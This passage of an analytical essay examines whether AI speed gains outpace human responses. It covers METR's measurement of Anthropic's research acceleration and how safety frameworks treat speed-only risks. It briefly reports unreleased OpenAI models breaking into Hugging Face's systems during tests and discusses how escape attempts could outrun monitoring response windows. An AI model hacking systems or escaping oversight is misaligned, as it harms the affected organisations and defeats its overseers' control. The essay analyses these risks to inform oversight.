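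A weak baseline can make AI look faster or more capable than it is. METR's time horizons depend on how long a few people took to complete the tasks, and METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

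Weak baselines therefore distort a trend less than they distort any single figure. But whether a response comes before the harm depends on single figures. If testers measure 10 days for a process, a 14-day response looks too slow. If they are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the process might really take 23 days, and the response would be fast enough.

The results also go out of date quickly. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. If efficiency on TasteVal keeps doubling every three months, a study that takes six months to run and publish will describe models a quarter as efficient as the latest ones.

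This objection is weaker for the parts of a speed test that don't involve a model. Delivery times, cell growth rates and the hours a security team needs to investigate an alert don't change with every new model release. Testers could measure these occasionally and repeat only the steps that use AI.

More seriously, the tasks people most want to test are becoming harder to time and judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. When a task would take a person months, testers may have to estimate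 the time without AI instead of measuring it, which makes the acceleration factor partly a guess.

It is also hard to tell whether AI and human work on open-ended tasks meets the same standard. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Comparing the minutes a model might take with the weeks a person needs would be meaningless if only the person's design works. Computers can check much code and mathematics automatically, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take longer than choosing it, with or without AI.

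## The acceleration of AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have capability thresholds for AI research that a company reaches when it improves its models a certain number of times faster than before. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold.

Research gets this treatment because AI systems help build their successors. Speeding up AI research leads to better AI sooner, including better AI for research, whereas speeding up a task like bookkeeping only gets the same accounts finished sooner. This is the "indirect reach" that Bostrom attributed to fast minds, and it makes AI research the area where a gain in speed is most likely to lead to new capabilities.

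### A factor of two and a factor of five

In March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like.

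Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold applied to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the overall rate at which models improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. On April 2 Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate. Doubling that rate is much harder, because progress also depends on the computers that run experiments and train models, which don't get faster when researchers become more productive.

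The policy changed again in July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the current threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a year of progress as large "as one would see in two years at baseline", under these conditions:

- Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it.
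- The comparison is with the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, and with the progress it would expect today without AI's contribution.
- Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A company that doubled its pace purely by hiring more people or buying more computers wouldn't meet this threshold.

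The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, gives two ways to reach its highest threshold for self-improving AI. The first is for AI to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The second is for a model to outperform the best human research scientists.

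Critics say both of OpenAI's tests are met too late. If research already runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles every year, it reaches five times the old pace after about 16 months. By then the company has made more than four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If "several months" means six, it makes at least another two and a half years' worth before the threshold applies. The framework also doesn't define a generational improvement precisely enough for an outsider to check the claim.

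One advantage of a high threshold is that measurement errors are less likely to trigger it. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. Because they fall on both sides of 2, they don't show whether the company has passed that level, but all are well below 5.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR produced those estimates with much more access than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free. The team neither asked for nor received direct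 access to the unreleased models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test results into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of this acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including these models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

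The confidence interval leaves out a bigger source of uncertainty, which is how the hard and easy tasks are spread along the scoring scale. Suppose a model's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. Progress has nearly doubled only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point at the bottom, and that depends on the spread. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when this assumption was changed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

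When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 17 months, well short of two years' worth. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

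Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have results that somebody can check, so the finding may not carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on more and more of the tests, which makes further progress harder to see.

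Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team considered most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. According to METR, the company's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

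Anthropic's reason for the redactions is self-serving but hard to dismiss. If the details would help competitors speed up, publishing them would add to the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. A government body could read them without publishing them, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could say where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticized redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

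METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that training compute hadn't grown fast enough to explain the change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

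Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Because the researchers are running experiments they would otherwise have left out, this isn't a speed-only gain, but it does suggest that programming was a bottleneck. AI systems couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though staff described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

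### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's published view of its own pace changed several times during 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A threshold based on full automation also overlooks this speedup, because a laboratory could be working several times faster while people still made every important decision.

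In August Anthropic published another risk report, covering its models up to July 15. It said that AI was speeding up progress, but "by less than a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

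METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that the factor was 1.97. The difference from 2 is tiny compared with the measurement error, so METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

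Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

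The day before, Anthropic had said in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the documentation covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns the future of Anthropic's research.

A forecast can give safety staff more time to prepare. Test scores measure models that already exist, so a company that waits for them to show a doubling will already have been working at the faster pace for some time. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also announced the result in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom.

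Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, judging by METR's published figures. Whether it had depends on which baseline Anthropic uses. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would therefore be twice as fast as it was historically, but only about 1.7 times as fast as Anthropic could expect today without AI. The policy mentions both baselines, and METR's two central guesses put Anthropic at the threshold by the historical baseline and below it by the other.

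Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for dangerous behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans stronger security and more thorough tests of its models' goals. The company warned investors that it might lose sight of some processes as Claude takes over more of the work. Speed makes this problem worse, and the records would help address it. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications."

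### Cotra's arithmetic

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more, based on several assumptions.

Cotra assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new training method that gets the same result from half the compute is as good as having twice the compute. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add up. Cotra also assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Let s be the share of past progress that came from better algorithms, and suppose that algorithms now improve m times as fast. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

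s × m + (1 − s).

For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before, where s is the share of past progress they supplied. That is three times as fast if they supplied half of it, and 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

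The next assumption concerns how researchers improve algorithms. They need ideas and working programs, which take labor, and they need compute to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other. If labor grows by a factor of L and experiment compute by a factor of C, both compared with their old trends, then

m = √(L × C).

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, C is 1 and L is m squared. Research labor must therefore be 4 to 9 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

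Cotra's last step is that ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary gain after several months at this pace is about 10x, but stresses that it could be much more or less.

The same formulas show how much Anthropic's clarification in April mattered. If AI doubled only researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would then be 21 to 28% faster, far short of the doubling that the policy requires.

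Squaring m has the largest effect on the answer. If labor counts for 55% and compute for 45%, weights that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has used, the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3.5 to 7.4. Extra experiment compute would lower it further. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute is at twice its old trend, labor needs to be only about 3 times as productive. The formula also sets no limit on how much labor alone can speed up progress. It implies that a laboratory with a hundred times the labor and no extra compute could improve its algorithms ten times as fast, which seems optimistic if a shortage of compute already delays most experiments.

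Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, and the developers in its 2025 trial had badly overestimated their own speedup.

The amount of code that people write suggests a smaller gain. The eightfold increase in the second quarter of 2026 is consistent with research labor growing by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.8, depending on how much of the code is useful. By Cotra's formulas, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. Models have improved since the spring, so the gain in October may have been larger. If it wasn't, either something besides labor contributed to the acceleration or the true figure is closer to METR's lower estimates.

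Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because much of the work can't be divided. Anthropic often doesn't specify which kind of gain it means in its statements about productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked the company for a precise definition, such as how much AI speeds up each person's work.

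Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which better models speed up research further and that research produces better models, leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a much stronger claim than the calculation of past gains, because it holds only if the gain in labor outweighs both the shortage of experiment compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks that might show whether this will happen. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so forecasters have recently been too cautious as well.

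### Other explanations for the speedup

Anthropic's research may have accelerated because the company ran more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute, because new ideas are of little use until someone tests them. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this additional compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

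A rough calculation gives a similar result. With Greenblatt's weights, if labor and experiment compute both grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the gain in algorithms on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a contribution from experiment compute, because a company can run far more small experiments without growing its largest training runs any faster.

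If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI still set off the whole acceleration. Even so, the distinction between compute and researcher productivity matters to anyone who wants to slow research down, because compute needs chips and electricity, which are easier to count than a researcher's ideas. Tadepalli concludes that rules should restrict research compute.

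The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has more recently proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic was only benefiting from the same training method a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

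This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models, since some of those companies had made the change earlier. It fits less well with METR's belief that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but METR has published little evidence for that belief.

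If a new training method caused the speedup, the pace should stay at about twice the old one or fall back as the easy gains run out, whereas if AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. Another year of data could therefore settle much of the argument, but if AI assistance is the cause, that year may contain more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that further acceleration seem likely, so the company doesn't have to wait for that data.

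### Institutions that keep their old pace

Faster research can be dangerous even if no single discovery is. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while the people and institutions that must handle the results speed up much less. They illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, so at ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months between the two. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the president's advisers would have chosen a different and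 much riskier course.

These examples assume a tenfold acceleration of all technology. METR estimates a factor of about two, and only for AI models on well-specified tasks. At that speed, the missile crisis would have lasted six and a half days, which is uncomfortably short but leaves time to think.

A backlog can grow at a much lower speed. Suppose that AI research produces three new risks every two years and that regulators can deal with two a year, so they keep up with time to spare. If research doubles its pace, it produces three risks a year, and the backlog grows by one each year. After three years, three risks are waiting, and a new one has to wait 18 months before anyone starts on it. None of the risks is worse than before, so a reviewer who checked each one separately would find nothing unusual.

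The race model compares one harmful process with one response, so it misses this kind of exposure. In both cases, though, the danger depends on how much spare capacity institutions have, which is harder to find out than the pace of research. If regulators could deal with four risks a year, for example, doubling the pace of research would create no lasting backlog.

Outside oversight of Anthropic seems to lag behind its research. METR published its review of the company's July models on November 5, 113 days after the date the report covered. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made what used to be 226 days' worth of progress in that time. The reviewers had access to internal data, but Anthropic had still moved on by the time the review came out. Anthropic has also admitted that it recognized an acceleration only after it happened, so even the people closest to the research can be slow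 to notice.

Institutions do sometimes speed up, however. CISA issued its three-day patching deadline about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and US regulators authorized a COVID-19 vaccine within a year. They were responding to dangers they could already see. Acting quickly is harder when an acceleration shows up first in a company's internal test scores. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. At the time, METR's staff were inside the company measuring how fast it was moving.

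AI could help institutions too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to leave some problems for better AI to solve. But they argue that this won't work for problems that arrive before that AI does, or for decisions that are hard to reverse. A regulator could use AI to read a thousand pages of evidence in an afternoon and still have to give companies 60 days to comment on a proposed rule.

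### The reply that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, the much slower process by which people and organizations change how they work. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Faster invention doesn't speed up adoption, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually and leave time to adjust. This is Amdahl's argument applied to a whole economy, with adoption as the bottleneck.

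Sales figures are one way to test the claim. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Few technologies have sold this quickly, so customers are clearly willing to try AI much faster than factory owners adopted electric motors.

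But the rise in the growth rate is less impressive than it looks. According to Todd, OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose a large company with revenue of 10 grows 3.5-fold every year, and a small one with revenue of 1 grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

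Revenue is also weak evidence of how deeply customers have changed their work. A law firm can buy an AI subscription for every employee in a week and still have a partner read every contract before it goes out. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about changes in how people work, so the sales figures don't refute it.

Their reply works best for harms that depend on adoption. Suppose the worry is that hospitals will let a faulty AI system prescribe drugs. If hospitals take five years to approve such a system, researchers have five years to find the fault, and faster AI research wouldn't shorten that wait.

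The argument that slow adoption delays a model's effects is weaker when nobody outside the laboratory has to adopt anything. Anthropic's researchers can start using a new model as soon as it is ready, before the public has heard of it, and they have every reason to change how they work if it helps. Attackers don't need institutional approval either. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still being tested at OpenAI, so the harm came before any customer had the chance to adopt them.

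MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow institutions as a danger and Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a protection, and either can be right. In the race model, if the harm has to pass through the organizations adopting AI, slow adoption lengthens A, the time to harm. If the harm can bypass them, slow adoption lengthens only D, the time to respond. A hospital that takes five years to approve an AI system for prescribing is safer from that system's mistakes, but taking five years to approve one for detecting intruders makes the hospital easier to attack.

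## How safety frameworks and laws treat speed

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for AI research partly as multiples of an earlier pace of progress. For chemical, biological and cyber risks, developers mostly describe what somebody could do with a model's help, although some of the wording could also cover gains in speed.

In a hypothetical case, a skilled group already knows how to cause a serious harm and needs 50 days to do it. An AI model cuts this to 10 days, with the same people, method and result, so the acceleration factor is 5. Responders who need 14 days would have finished well before the group without the model, but now finish four days too late.

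### Chemical and biological thresholds

The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. A model meets the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets the second, which concerns new kinds of weapons and well-funded teams, if it can "functionally substitute" for experts so rare that there may be only hundreds in the world. The skilled group in the example fits neither threshold, because its members aren't beginners and don't need a rare expert.

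An earlier version of Anthropic's policy might have covered such a group. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities" of moderately resourced state weapons programs. A program that finishes in a fifth of the time has arguably been substantially uplifted. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May to better match the threat it was worried about. The current wording suits a team that lacks a key expert, but it no longer clearly covers speeding up a state program that already employs one and may be held back mainly by time.

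Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is described as AI that could "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, with weapons development as one example. But the company currently tests only for AI research, and both ways of meeting the threshold concern AI research. A fivefold speedup in weapons research could therefore fit the general description without meeting the threshold.

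OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar gap between its general description and its thresholds. It defines its biological and chemical category as the ability to "accelerate and expand access to" research. But a model reaches the High level by enabling novices to create known threats, and the Critical level by enabling an expert to create a dangerous new one or by carrying out the whole process without people. A model that only helps experts create a known threat sooner reaches neither level.

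OpenAI comes closest to covering the example in its entry on nuclear and radiological threats, which raises concerns about AI that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That wording includes both factors that matter in the race model: how long the process takes and whether anyone can respond in time. However, OpenAI lists this as an area for further research and hasn't set a threshold for it.

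Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes speed only for new biological weapons. In one scenario, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a novel agent. For known weapons, the scenarios involve small groups gaining skills they lacked, or skilled groups becoming able to produce or upgrade an agent. The fivefold speedup would therefore count for a new weapon but not for a known one, even if responders were equally unprepared for both.

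Google DeepMind instead uses expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In September 2025 it added a threshold for manipulative AI that could cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks use the same idea. Under this test, a speedup matters if it makes harm more likely or more severe. In the example, cutting 50 days to 10 does so, but cutting 500 days to 100 would not, because responders would still finish first. This test fits the race model better than the other companies' wording does, but the company needs to know how long responders take to apply it. The threshold for weapons also concerns actors with low to medium resources, so it might not cover a well-funded group.

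The gap for experts and known weapons is less serious than it looks. Much of the work in biology involves living things, deliveries and failed experiments, so an AI system that speeds up only the thinking is unlikely to make the whole process five times as fast, but this reasoning doesn't apply to software.

### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High for cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. This criterion also covers many speed gains, because a group that finishes each attack in a fifth of the time can carry out five times as many in a year. But if AI sped up the group's existing steps and people still had to direct each one, OpenAI could reasonably decide that the bottleneck remained.

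All three of Meta's cyber scenarios involve attacks or scams carried out for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be possible without advanced AI. The example would count if the attack caused mass casualties or a significant financial loss.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. A company can therefore respond to a risk its policy leaves out, but outsiders then have no published standard for judging its next decision.

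| Developer | Known biological or chemical harm, 50 days cut to 10 | Known cyberattack, 50 days cut to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold met | No cyber threshold |
| OpenAI | No threshold met | High, if AI removes a bottleneck to running more attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Only if expected harm rises enough | Only if expected harm rises enough |
| Meta | No threshold met, because the weapon isn't new | High, if the damage is large enough |

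Meta's tests don't measure the time that its scenarios mention. The company first gives a model simple hacking challenges and ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. A model that solves a challenge only 13% of the time on any one attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten, since

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75.

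A model gets the same score whether each attempt takes a minute or a day. Meta's example of a High rating is a model that breaks into a realistic company network without setting off any alerts. That example would cover a slow, quiet attacker but not a noisy one that finishes before anyone reads the alert.

OpenAI's description of its newest models shows a similar mismatch. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyber risk, and warned of attacks at "unprecedented speed and scale". *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached that level. But a model reaches Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack. A model that carried out only familiar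 attacks would not reach Critical, even if it did so at unprecedented speed.

### "Net new" and "uniquely enable"

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria, based partly on an earlier Meta framework. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without advanced AI. Meta has nearly the same rule. Neither company includes time alongside factors such as scale and cost, although both present these factors as examples.

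Whether the harm counts as net new depends on how someone describes it. A skilled group could already cause the damage in 50 days, so "a skilled group causes this damage" isn't net new, but "a skilled group causes this damage within 14 days" is. The second description is more useful when responders need 14 days, but the rule doesn't require it.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to requiring that a danger meet all five criteria at once. One criterion, that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, involves speed, but it concerns how quickly people feel the harm, not how quickly somebody can cause it.

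The "net new" rule doesn't exclude faster cyberattacks, because OpenAI applies it when choosing which categories of risk to track, and cyber risk is already one of them. The rule matters more for harms that nobody tracks yet. If AI made a slow, familiar harm happen too fast for the authorities to respond, a company could decide that the harm wasn't new and never create a category for it.

OpenAI's wording is stricter at its highest level, Critical, which covers capabilities that create a "qualitatively new threat vector". This seems to exclude speed-only gains outside the company's separate category for AI research. Meta rates a model Critical if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios and the company can't reduce the risk, or if further development could itself contribute substantially to such a scenario.

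Meta's wording doesn't settle how long an actor could realistically have spent on a task, so it is unclear whether AI uniquely enables an attack that it only speeds up. The group could carry out the attack without AI, which suggests it doesn't. But if responders always stopped the slow version, only the fast version would succeed, and Meta could argue that AI uniquely enabled it.

The difference between the two levels matters because High safeguards mostly apply before release, while Critical ones also apply during development. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models had reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. If a model escapes from a test, the speed of its attack matters even though no customer can use the model.

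### Speed that a test of one model can miss

A company can test a model thoroughly and still learn little about how fast people will be able to work with it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests before release are becoming less informative because of "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. They describe three main kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from using more computing power when the model answers.
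- *Systems gain* comes from the software around the model, such as tools, instructions and teams of agents.
- *Asset gain* comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data or special equipment.

The paper is about ability rather than speed, and one can rise while the other falls. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Writing more text to reach an answer usually takes longer, unless the model's owner buys faster hardware.

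Running many attempts at once can improve speed without changing the model. If an attempt takes ten minutes and succeeds 13% of the time, a user who makes one attempt at a time needs about 77 minutes on average to succeed. A user who runs 20 attempts at once has a 94% chance of success within ten minutes. The model would get the same score in Meta's test in both cases.

Better software can have the same effect. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools for reading and debugging code, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown flaw. Goemans and colleagues point out that once someone works out how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, even if the developer keeps control of the model. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers built their own system around Claude Code, which kept the work moving between human decisions.

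Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what this software can achieve. Many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The researchers reply that more actors can reach dangerous abilities as cheaper models improve, and that other safeguards should complement model testing rather than replace it. The objection is weaker for speed than for ability, because a model's quality doesn't limit how many copies somebody can run or how fast their computers are.

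The companies partly allow for these gains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with AI laws, treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Meta tests models with the tools it expects to provide, and publishes a new report if later changes "materially increase capabilities" in the areas it tracks. After smaller changes, a model keeps its old risk rating. If Meta doesn't count speed as a capability, a change that made every attack five times as fast could count as a small one.

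Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model "over a given timespan". That question would cover speed if the timespan were set to the time responders need. Developers can't anticipate every system users will build, so the paper also recommends monitoring how people use models after release. Cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of computing, for example, but dangerous work may not stand out from ordinary heavy use, and privacy rules limit how closely the companies can look.

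### Testing intervals

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the latest one can therefore be seven months out of date. If abilities doubled every three months, as models' efficiency on the TasteVal research tasks has, they would grow by a factor of

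2^(7/3) ≈ 5

in that time. The fivefold speedup in the example could thus arrive between two reports that both came out on schedule. Efficiency in choosing experiments isn't the same as speed in causing harm, but the comparison shows how much can change.

The actual gap should usually be shorter, because Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For certain risks from models it uses internally, it promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model is significantly more dangerous. But a better system built around an old model wouldn't necessarily prompt either analysis.

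Testing more often doesn't always help. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested models every three months. It extended the interval to six months in 2024, after finding that frequent tests took staff time away from better ones. Some evidence takes too long to gather for either schedule. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

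In one of Meta's scenarios for losing control of AI, new abilities emerge "faster than the organization's evaluation processes". The scenario compares the speed of AI development with the speed of testing, so it would still make sense if both became ten times as fast. Meta doesn't say how it would measure either speed.

Companies can also act before a test is conclusive. OpenAI began tightening security around Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities, 25 days before it confirmed them. If it had waited for confirmation, development would have continued under the old precautions for those 25 days.

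OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a response time for dangerous behavior inside the company's own laboratory. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The whole response can take about an hour, so it would stop an escape attempt that took three hours after the first sign of trouble, but not one five times as fast, which would take 36 minutes.

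### What three laws count as severe

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large AI developers to publish or explain how they manage the most serious risks. The companies still mostly choose their own thresholds.

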